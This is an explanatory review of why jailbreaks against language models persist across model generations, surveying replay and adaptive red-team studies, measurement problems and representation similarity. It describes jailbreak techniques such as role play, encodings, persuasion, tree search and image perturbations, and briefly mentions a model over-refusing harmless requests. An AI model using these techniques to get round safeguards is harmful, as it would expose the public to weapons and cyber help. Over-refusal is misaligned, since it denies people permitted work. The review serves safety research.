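# Why Safeguard Vulnerabilities Persist Across Successive Model Generations

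## How safeguards are built and what it means for a weakness to persist

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to keep those models from helping with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and other harms. Safeguards are the measures that serve this purpose, such as refusals trained into the model, filters on its inputs or outputs, and controls on who may hold an account. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. New models come out every few months, and each release is a chance to block the jailbreaks that people found in the last one, but some still work. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, reported that a public jailbreak written for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had refused every direct harmful request. Whether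 this is one weakness that persisted or two similar ones depends on how the developer made the second model and how one defines "weakness".

### From raw text to a safeguarded model

The Olmo 3 family is a good example of how models are made because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes nearly everything about the process, while most developers publish little. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, in which the network adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter runs follow, one focused on mathematics, code and general knowledge, the other on long documents. All this took about 47 days for the larger model. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, and it has learned many abilities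 from its training data that nobody wants it to use for strangers.

A developer can do this stage from scratch or build on an earlier model. DeepSeek started from scratch for V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a redesigned attention mechanism, a different optimiser and 33 trillion tokens of pretraining for the Pro model, with some parts of the architecture kept from V3. A major new model in a family is a generation, and a smaller update within a generation is a point release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", while the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that the later version "is based on Gemini 3 Pro". *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, refers to Gemini 3.6 Flash for both architecture and training data. Such a point release presumably starts from its predecessor's weights and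 inherits any weaknesses in them. A model trained from scratch may still reuse old data or an old training recipe.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and most safety training happens at this stage. Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

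Models learn to refuse mostly during supervised fine-tuning, and later training can weaken those refusals. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often the smaller Olmo 3 model gave unsafe answers at each stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should decline, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. For the ordinary chat version, the rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose again after DPO and was 3.9% in the finished model. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate doubled from 4.8% after fine-tuning to 9.8% in the finished model. The stages differ in data as well as method, so these results don't establish that DPO itself caused the increases.

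Post-training is also easy to reuse, because its materials are files and scripts that fit any base model. Ettinger and colleagues built new datasets for every stage, but the data list reprinted in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also includes 302,406 examples from WildChat, an older archive of chatbot conversations, and 10,957 from CoCoNot, a 2024 set of requests that a model should refuse. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the institute reused an existing recipe, Tülu 3, for the previous generation, though it sampled some new answers for the preference pairs from the models in training. DeepSeek's V4 had new weights, but its post-training "largely mirrored" that of V3.2, except that the company replaced one reinforcement-learning stage with distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of others.

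The last layer consists of the filters and account rules around the finished model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect misuse and jailbreak attempts. When a classifier flags a request about, for example, cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of those safeguards lifted for approved users. The classifiers extend ones that Anthropic already ran on earlier models. Filters and models can therefore change independently, and a filter can change overnight. If an attack stops working between two versions, the filter may have improved while the model remained equally vulnerable.

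### Measuring whether an attack works

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = attempts judged to have produced harmful help ÷ all attempts × 100%

Whether an attempt counts as a successful jailbreak depends heavily on which model judges it. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave five judge models from different vendors the same 6,840 apparent successes against three Claude models. One judge classified 20.0% of them as harmful, and another classified 66.5% as harmful. Franco counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judges classified it as harmful.

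The number of tries matters too, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell, Brinkmann and He (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, 2025) sampled ten responses per prompt and had a judge model score each from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. They took the mean as the jailbreak's strength and the maximum as its success. A prompt that draws nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1, so how badly the safeguard failed depends on the measure.

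All this makes it risky to compare rates across generations. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark's earlier release showed a rise of 19.8%. The consortium warns against reading the difference as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and evaluators all changed between releases.

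### Four things that could persist

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that discusses a detective novel with readers and must never reveal the murderer. The developer fine-tunes it on several thousand direct English questions about the ending, each paired with a polite refusal. A reader then asks it to write the front page of the village newspaper for the morning after the arrest, and the chatbot names the murderer in the article.

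The developer can block that exact prompt in an afternoon, and anyone who replays it on the next version will get a refusal. But other readers ask for the inspector's diary or the trial transcript, which are also documents from inside the story. If the developer blocks those requests too, by training on hundreds of such documents, someone can still ask for a crossword with the culprit's name in it. A crossword isn't a document from the story, but it works for the same reason the newspaper did. The chatbot learned to refuse questions about the murderer, but not other writing tasks that reveal the name as a by-product. Jailbreaks that work for the same underlying reason form a weakness class, and this class has persisted through two fixes that each blocked the requests they targeted.

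The root cause of this class of weakness is in training. The developer taught the chatbot to refuse using a narrow set of examples, while its abilities came from an enormous one. Even if the developer blocks every writing task anyone can think of, a reader may still get the name by asking a plain question in Welsh, which is a different class of weakness with the same root cause. If the next generation of the chatbot can draw, a picture of the arrest may also reveal the name. That weakness would be new, not one the developer had neglected to fix, but it would come from the same way of training.

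In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested some thirty attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own safety testing. They labelled the results by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success. A popular role-play attack succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role play. That training seems to have gone too far, because Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless control request under those role-play attacks. Yet for every one of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded against Claude v1.3.

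Replaying an old prompt on a new model is therefore better evidence that a weakness persists than that it has been fixed. If the prompt still works, the technique behind it does too, and the wider class of weakness very probably remains. But a failure shows only that this particular prompt no longer works, and the same technique may still succeed with a different one.

### Persistence, regression and resemblance

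The newspaper prompt might work on the third version of the chatbot because no version ever blocked it, which is persistence. If the second version refused it after a fix and the third answers again, perhaps because someone left the extra refusal examples out of the new training mix, that is a regression: something that worked in the old version fails in the new one. In another case, which resembles both, the third version can search the web and copies the murderer's name from a reader's review. The prompt and the leak are the same as before, but the weakness is new, and restoring the old refusal examples may not fix it.

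Comparing how often an attack succeeds on two models can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues tested requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, and got on-topic harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo 3% of the time and from GPT-4 34% of the time. Someone who saw only those two numbers would report a regression. But 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were neither refusals nor answers, because it couldn't make sense of the encoding. That inability had protected the older model from the attack, and GPT-4 lost the protection because it could decode the requests.

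A successor model can be less safe than its predecessor. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares predecessors and successors from nine product families on misconduct by AI agents, which is a different problem from jailbreaks. With the same 40 scenarios and the same panel of four judges, the rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, by as much as 22.8 percentage points for Grok. These results don't show whether the increases came from old faults returning or new ones appearing.

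Franco found a sequence that looks more like a regression. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker frames a request persuasively and gets only one try. By the four-of-five rule, this succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the point release Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the jump, and the low figure for Fable 5 doesn't prove that anyone had fixed the weakness. To call this a regression with confidence, one would want the developer's record of what changed between the versions. Testing only the newest model can't show whether a weakness persisted, returned or merely resembles an old one.

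### Two proposed root causes

For the deepest of the four levels, researchers still mostly start from two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023.

Wei and colleagues called one reason safety training fails "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. Wei and colleagues tested this by changing single elements of their attacks. GPT-4 complied with 22% of harmful requests when told to begin its answer in an eager tone, and with 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. Rules forbidding the usual refusal phrases led it to comply with 25%, while reversing those rules led it to comply with none. They traced the conflict to the training objective. The published objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewards good answers but also penalises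 drift from the base model and includes a term for predicting pretraining text, so safety has to be traded against the other terms even during safety training.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining is far broader than safety training, so a model ends up with abilities that safety training didn't cover. The detective chatbot has this problem, as GPT-4 did with Base64. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would fix neither problem and might make this one worse, since safety training would have to cover each new ability. Both causes come from the training method, so one would expect them to reappear in every generation trained that way. As evidence, they noted that the same attack principles had worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, "even if specific prompts require modification".

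Developers have since closed many of the known gaps. Franco made nearly 47,000 attempts on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using encodings, ciphers and other fixed disguises, and confirmed success in 0.17% and 0.04% of them, respectively. In 2023, Base64 alone had succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. The judging was stricter in 2026, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Attacks that rewrite the request in response to each refusal still succeeded 8.52% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5. These results roughly fit mismatched generalisation, which predicts that safety training works where developers have extended it and fails elsewhere. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends this idea to compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually.

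Research on the internals of models complicates the simplest version of mismatched generalisation, in which the model fails to notice that a request is harmful. According to the survey of earlier research in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and some jailbreaks weaken the refusal while leaving the judgement of harm intact. Angell and colleagues think the problem is "not merely" that safety training generalises badly, and suspect a flaw in how models represent text, which similar models would share. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) presents jailbreaks as acting on several stages of a model's processing rather than exploiting a single loophole.

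Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and they acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. Uncertainty about the root cause also makes it uncertain how to classify weaknesses. A weakness class is a group of jailbreaks that work for the same reason, so researchers who disagree about the reasons will sort the jailbreaks differently and may disagree about whether a class has survived.

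## What happens when old attacks are tried on new models

Researchers can compare a new model with an old one in two ways. In a replay test, they run a stored attack unchanged on the new model. In an adaptive test, they search for new attacks that work on it. The same model can do well on a replay test and much worse on an adaptive one. Results also depend heavily on whether researchers count every non-refusal as a successful attack, or only harmful answers.

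### Replaying stored attacks

Struppek and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tried an old DeepSeek jailbreak, which someone had shared on social media, on V4-Pro. The jailbreak asks the model to behave as if it were in an unrestricted developer test. Combined with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, it succeeded every time and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks took longer, about 45 and 150 minutes, and succeeded slightly less often, 99.6% of the time. The old jailbreak still worked even though DeepSeek had pretrained V4 from scratch. Because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, it cannot remove the weakness from copies people already have.

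The write-up doesn't give the number of requests or identify who judged the answers. It reports that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, which makes it less likely that the team counted compliant but useless answers as successes. But one jailbreak that still works on a newer model isn't enough to estimate what share of jailbreaks do.

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested whether attacks found on one generation of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, work on others. The study covered four generations, with models of 7 to 31 billion weights. An evolutionary search generated the attacks. It combined each harmful request from HarmBench, a standard collection, with one of six strategies (such as role play or a claim of authority) and one of six encodings (including none). A small judge model, Llama-3.1-8B,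 scored the answers, and the search varied and recombined the attacks that scored well. It kept an archive of the best attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, so that variants of one successful attack couldn't fill the archive. Mitra ran this search three times against each generation, then replayed every archive on the other three generations.

The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for the model that the search targeted and a column for the model that received the attacks:

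T(i, j) = attacks from model i's archive that succeed on model j ÷ all attacks in model i's archive × 100%

The diagonal entries, where i and j are the same model, give the attacks' success rate on the model they were developed against. If i is the older model, the entry shows how well old attacks work on a newer one. If i is the newer model, it shows whether recent attacks exploit a flaw its predecessors already had.

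When each archive of attacks was tested on the Gemma generation it was developed against, the attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. No archive averaged more than 7.9% on other generations. The Gemma 3 archive succeeded only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, so at most about one in fourteen of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4.

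Mitra also sent 400 HarmBench requests with no disguise. These got harmful answers 11.3% of the time from Gemma 3 and 4.6% of the time from Gemma 4, compared with 4.5–6.7% and 1.4–2.8% for the replayed attacks. So disguises that the search had refined against one generation worked less well on these two models than no disguise. The comparison is rough, because the archives and the plain requests cover the types of harm in different proportions, but it suggests that very little of what the search found was useful against other models.

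### Answers that aren't refusals but aren't harmful either

The first version of the same paper made it look as if attacks carried over freely between generations until Gemma 4, where Google seemed to have found fixes that generalised. Mitra had counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and by that measure replayed attacks succeeded 49–52% of the time on Gemma 1, 44–46% on Gemma 3 and 14–18% on Gemma 4. In the revision of November 2026, an attack succeeds only if the judge model labels the answer both non-refusing and harmful, and transfer falls to 1.4–7.9% across all pairs of generations. Because few attacks transfer between any two generations, the low rate on Gemma 4 is much weaker evidence of a general fix, as Mitra now acknowledges.

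The old measure overstated success by a factor of two to three on the model the attacks were developed against, and by a factor of six to sixteen when they were replayed on other models. The gap is probably wider on replay because the search had selected attacks for getting harmful answers out of one particular model. Another model may go along with the prompt without giving a harmful answer. For example, the detective chatbot, asked for the village newspaper on the morning after the arrest, might write a front page about the flower show, which isn't a refusal but doesn't reveal the murderer.

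In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on a different model. They ran 660 jailbreak prompts on GPT-4o mini, set aside the answers containing refusal phrases, and labelled the remaining 330 by hand. Their accuracy figures imply that only 73 of the 330, or 22%, were complete answers to the harmful question. Eight judging methods from earlier papers agreed with the human labels on between 29% and 81% of these answers.

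Some of Mitra's findings held when the measure changed. Gemma 3 was the easiest generation to break in all three runs by either measure, and was also the weakest against undisguised requests. Mitra withdrew the claim that this was statistically significant, because three runs per model can't produce a p-value below 0.10. The judge is another weak point, since a larger model confirmed the label on only 34 of 46 answers that the small one had labelled harmful.

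Gemma 4, the newest model, resisted nearly all the stored attacks, but fresh attacks still often succeeded on one subject, misinformation. They worked 52.8% of the time, down from 79.6% on Gemma 3, while the success rate of fresh cybercrime attacks fell from 83.3% to 1.9%. This is what one would expect if particular prompts had stopped working while a broader weakness persisted. However, the misinformation rate varied widely between runs, and attacks on the same subject may work for different reasons.

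### The same questions for two or three generations

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), researchers at the data company Appen, tested four models and later their four successors on the same 726 prompts. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their faults, wrote 363 harmful scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Human raters scored each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

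In this first analysis, from February 2026, GPT and Claude had become easier to jailbreak, while Pixtral and Qwen had become somewhat harder. Three months later, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared the same eight models on the same prompts and reached a different conclusion.

| Older and newer model | ASR, February analysis | ASR, May analysis (English prompts) |
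|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 19.2% → 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 10.7% → 11.3% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 62.4% → 50.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 38.6% → 31.2% |

GPT now shows a slight fall instead of a rise, and Claude's rise has almost disappeared. The May paper's headline figures for the newer models combine results from English and Spanish prompts, but the older models never received the Spanish ones. Combining them makes GPT-5 and Pixtral Large look better still, at 14.7% and 41.2%, but makes Qwen Omni look slightly worse, at 33.4%, and leaves Claude unchanged.

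The choice of raters may explain the discrepancy. Ford and colleagues had ratings from twelve English speakers, but in May they used only nine of them, to match a panel of nine Spanish speakers. If nothing else changed, the three they dropped must have found harm in about half of GPT-5's answers, compared with 18% for the nine they kept. The May paper counts any rating above 1 as a success, so a few strict raters who often see mild harm can raise the rate substantially. Differences between raters also matter for the comparison between generations, because a panel of seventeen rated the older models. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, which gave the raters more text in which to find harm.

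Even with perfect raters, the two rates wouldn't show how many of the prompts that beat GPT-4o also beat GPT-5. Rates of 19% and 27% could come from the same prompts plus some new ones, or from two sets that don't overlap, and only in the first case would the old weaknesses have persisted. There was some continuity in how well techniques worked. Ford and colleagues found that openly telling a model to ignore its instructions worked badly on both generations. Role play worked best on the newer models.

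Scores also change between versions without any attack. In *The Moving Target* (ICML, 2026), Fan, Li and colleagues gave five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety to twelve open models, three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down, from one generation to the next. The researchers estimate that chance alone would produce a change of about 2.2 points. Scores fell in 47.5% of the comparisons. On a test of whether a model can tell which requests to refuse, Qwen fell from 74.2% to 65.5% to 63.7%, while Gemma rose from 64.2% to 77.8% and then stayed level.

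The models were small, with at most 12 billion weights. For the two safety tests, Fan and colleagues derived the correct answers by rule rather than having people judge each item. None of the tests involved jailbreaks. The audit is a good reason not to quote an old model's safety score for its successor, but it provides no evidence about whether any particular weakness persists.

### Searching afresh on each version

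Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is an adaptive test of three Claude models. The attacks on each model were one-shot persuasion and a tree search, in which an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. The combined success rate over 15,652 attempts per model was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest model.

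Fable 5 did well partly because it returned nothing in 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. An empty reply protects the public as well as a refusal does, but it shows little about how the model behaves when it does reply. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at fairly similar rates: 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion's success rates still differed among these attempts, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

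The main caveat is still that Franco changed the attacker model. Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on the first two models, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success about equally for persuasion and tree search, whereas the rise was far larger for persuasion. This argument seems weak. A one-shot persuasion attack depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while tree search gives a poor writer more chances, so a better writer might well help persuasion most. Franco's other argument is better. A stronger attacker shouldn't make any attack less successful, yet the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, so the model itself must have changed in at least some respects. Franco considers the direction of the overall change defensible but its size uncertain. Franco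 hasn't rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would settle the matter.

Fable 5 is the most robust of the three models at every threshold, but the ranking of the other two also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. If one or two are enough, Opus 4.8 is less robust than Fable 5.1.

The three models failed on different subjects. Requests about phishing and ransomware succeeded 26.7% of the time on Opus 4.8 and hardly ever on either Fable model. Requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, and misinformation was the worst subject for Fable 5. Someone who tested the successors only on Opus 4.8's worst failures would have seen a large improvement and missed the new ones. But the same general technique, giving a harmful request an innocent-looking frame, worked on all three models.

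Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) covered more model families, though older ones, in *Robustness Over Time*. They ran three automated jailbreak methods, including the same kind of tree search, on successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Resistance to jailbreaks improved in some newer versions and declined in others. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted the attacks best, and the next version did worse. The last GPT-4o version they tested resisted better than the earlier ones. The smallest Llama 3 chat model resisted two of the methods better than the smallest Llama 2 chat model, but it resisted the third less well.

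The preprint, *Robustness Over Time* (2023), concluded that upgraded models in all these families were no more robust than their predecessors. The published version finds only that updates don't consistently improve robustness. Besides jailbreaks, both conclusions cover misclassified text and failure to reject false answers, and performance on these can move in the opposite direction from jailbreak resistance. The GPT-3.5 version that resisted jailbreaks best was the worst of the three at classification. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems made that version worse at ordinary tasks, but they couldn't look inside the model to check.

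### Evidence that models are getting harder to jailbreak

Despite these mixed results, there has been some clear progress. For example, encodings and other fixed disguises failed almost completely on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco didn't run them on Fable 5.1, which became weaker against persuasion, so whether it kept this older gain is untested.

Huang and colleagues tried eleven jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models and counted an attack as successful only if the model completely answered the harmful question. Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a family. The strict criterion makes it unlikely that newer models merely sounded less compliant. But the researchers seem to have used the same 660 prompts throughout, so they were largely replaying old attacks, and the developers of the newer models had more time to train against published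 methods. Some smaller models also did better than larger ones only because they couldn't follow the complicated jailbreak instructions. GPT-3.5 was once safe from Base64 attacks for a similar reason.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures effort instead of success rates. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, and record how long it takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known attack. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than almost anything else.

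AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that they come from the same developer, so this may not be a comparison between a model and its successor. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the AISI team, Davies (2025) calls the time taken "a pretty rough metric" and gives other figures that show uneven progress. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies attributes the gains more to deliberate investment, for example in separate classifiers, than to models becoming cleverer. In a public competition that AISI helped to run, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

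The fortyfold figure may understate how much harder the second system was to break, because AISI's attackers were themselves improving. But AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The December 2025 figures appear to be its latest comparison of this kind. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If the technique becomes common, hours of expert work will no longer measure how much effort an attack takes.

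FAR.AI has begun to measure that cost in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This is compatible with Franco's successes on Fable 5, because FAR.AI looked for a reliable way to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, whereas Franco counted single successes across 55 kinds of harm, and very few of those on Fable 5 concerned cybersecurity. The leaderboard launched with only one model per developer, so it couldn't yet show a change between generations.

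### Which level each study measures

A weakness can persist as an exact prompt, a technique, a class of weakness or a root cause. Nearly all of this evidence concerns exact prompts and techniques.

| Study | What stayed the same between versions | Level it measures | What happened on newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | One public prompt | Exact prompt, and so its technique | Still worked |
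| Mitra, replay | Archives of evolved attacks | Exact prompt | Rarely worked |
| Mitra, fresh search | The search program | Technique | Worse on Gemma 3, better on Gemma 4 |
| Ford and colleagues | 726 prompts | Exact prompt, as an average | Better for Pixtral and Qwen, unclear for GPT and Claude |
| Franco | Two attack methods, but not the attacker model | Technique | Better on Fable 5, worse on Fable 5.1 |
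| Liu and colleagues | Three attack methods | Technique | Mixed |
| Huang and colleagues | Eleven methods, apparently with fixed prompts | Exact prompt, and partly technique | Mostly better |
| AISI | The goal of a universal jailbreak | None directly; effort to find any weakness | Much better in one pair of systems |
| Fan and colleagues | Benchmark questions without attacks | None | Scores moved both ways |

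No study in the table measures a weakness class, because that would require knowing why each attack works and then testing other attacks that work for the same reason. At least some attacks worked on every generation in these studies, but this doesn't identify the root cause. It is equally consistent with something in the way developers train models that keeps producing weaknesses and with a series of unrelated mistakes.

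Replay and adaptive tests give different results mainly because a search produces attacks fitted to the model it targets. On Gemma 4, replayed attacks succeeded at most 2.8% of the time and fresh ones 12.3%. On Gemma 3 the gap was wider, with rates of 6.7% and 33.7%. Developers can widen the gap further by training on known attacks. The success rate of replayed attacks can also fall without any fix if the new model responds differently to the old wording.

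A replay can also find a vulnerability that an adaptive test misses, because an adaptive test finds only what its search can reach. A program like Mitra's, which combines six strategies with six encodings, could easily miss a jailbreak that someone wrote by hand and posted online, which a replay would find in minutes. Adaptive results also depend on the attacker's skill, which is the problem with the figures for Fable 5.1, whereas a replayed attack is the same every time. The choice of test made no difference on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The old jailbreak and the other two attacks all succeeded almost every time, because the safeguards hardly worked against indirect requests.

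## Inherited weights and similar internal representations

The simplest reason a weakness persists is that the next release is mostly the same network, as many point releases probably are. Inherited weights can't explain why the jailbreak written for V3.2 still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has new weights. But two networks that share no weights may still represent text in similar ways, because they learned from similar text. A representation here is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input at one of its layers. If two models have similar representations, an input that gets past one model's safeguards may get past the other's for the same reason.

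### Which releases share a base model

Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Anthropic have disclosed whether some of their models share a base, but such disclosures can omit which stage of the earlier model the successor was trained from. The statement that Gemini 3.1 Pro is "based on Gemini 3 Pro" could mean that Google continued from the finished assistant, including its trained refusals, or that it returned to the base model and repeated post-training. The successor would inherit weaknesses from both pretraining and post-training in the first case, but only those from pretraining in the second, though repeating post-training might recreate the others.

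For many closed models, outsiders have little more than the version number to judge whether a new release was built from its predecessor's weights. Developers can choose any number they like, so the name Fable 5.1 suggests the same base as Fable 5 but doesn't prove it. When weights are open, anyone can directly compare those of two releases with the same architecture. Outsiders can't do this with closed models, so they can't tell whether a weakness was inherited or the developer recreated it.

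### What fine-tuned descendants inherit

Researchers can avoid this problem by making the descendants themselves. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned released, safety-trained chat models, each on five ordinary datasets of general instructions, code and mathematics. They ran a standard automated attack search on each original model, then tried the resulting attacks on its descendants. Attacks developed on a model's own parent transferred significantly better than attacks developed on unrelated models.

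The descendants inherited only some of the vulnerabilities, though. Across eight parent models, a classifier model judged that 9–40% of the attacks worked on both parent and descendant. The same search run directly on the descendants succeeded 30–70% of the time. Replaying the parent's attacks therefore produced about a third to just over half as many successes as a fresh search, even though the models were closely related.

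These descendants were trained on new tasks but received no new safety training, which is realistic for a company customising an open model. A developer preparing its own successor would normally add safety training, so fewer of the old attacks would probably still work.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why some attacks need shared weights and others don't. Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of internal numbers φ(x), then computes its output from them using a list of weights w. A second network could hold the same information in rotated form, with a matrix Q describing the rotation, and adjust its weights to match:

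first network: f(x) = w · φ(x)

second network: f′(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any text that works as an attack on one also works on the other. If an attacker instead adds a disturbance δ directly to the internal numbers, the first network's output shifts by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which may be quite different. For a random rotation, the best attack on the first network has an effect on the second that is, on average, √(2/(πH)) times as large, where H is how many internal numbers there are. When H is 4,096, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the opposite direction.

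Gupta and colleagues tested this on real language models, using attacks made of numbers fed straight into the network. These attacks almost never transferred between independently developed models, but they transferred consistently among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model produced by three fine-tuning runs. The versions' internal representations had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction, compared with below 0.05 for the independent models.

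A user can't mount this kind of attack by typing into a chatbot, but might be able to by uploading an image. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a 2026 version of the work, argues that images affect many models much as a direct disturbance does, because each model converts images with its own component, whereas text enters as discrete tokens. If so, an image tuned to break one model should often still work on a point release that keeps the weights but usually fail on a generation trained from scratch, while a text jailbreak could work on both.

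### Measuring how alike two models are

For text jailbreaks, then, a useful measure of similarity should ignore rotation. Angell, Brinkmann and He used one that does. For each harmless prompt in a large set, it finds the k other prompts whose representations are closest, first in model A and then in model B, and counts how many appear in both lists:

similarity(A, B) = average over all prompts i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| ÷ k

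Here N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of prompt i in model A. Rotating all the points together leaves the neighbours unchanged. The measure also works for models with different numbers of layers or different vocabularies, since it compares only lists of prompts.

Take four harmless prompts for two versions of the detective chatbot, with k = 1, so that each prompt has a single nearest neighbour.

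| Prompt | Nearest in old version | Nearest in new version | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who is the inspector? | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2. Write a poem about the inspector | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Where is the village? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Write a poem about the village | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The similarity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The old version groups prompts by form, questions with questions and poems with poems. The new version does the same except for the last prompt, which it places next to the other prompt about the village. A rival chatbot that grouped everything by subject would pair prompt 1 with 2 and prompt 3 with 4, so its similarity to the old version would be 0.

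The example also suggests how similarity on harmless prompts could matter for jailbreaks. If a model groups prompts by form, training it to refuse direct questions about the murderer may lead it to refuse other questions but not newspaper or crossword prompts. A successor that groups prompts the same way and learns from the same refusals would probably have the same gap.

The real measurements used prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The representations were taken from the last token of each prompt, at a layer in the middle or later part of the network. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said k was 100 and recalled using about 10,000 prompts. With those numbers, two unrelated sets of neighbours would overlap by about 1%.

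### Similarity and transfer across twenty models

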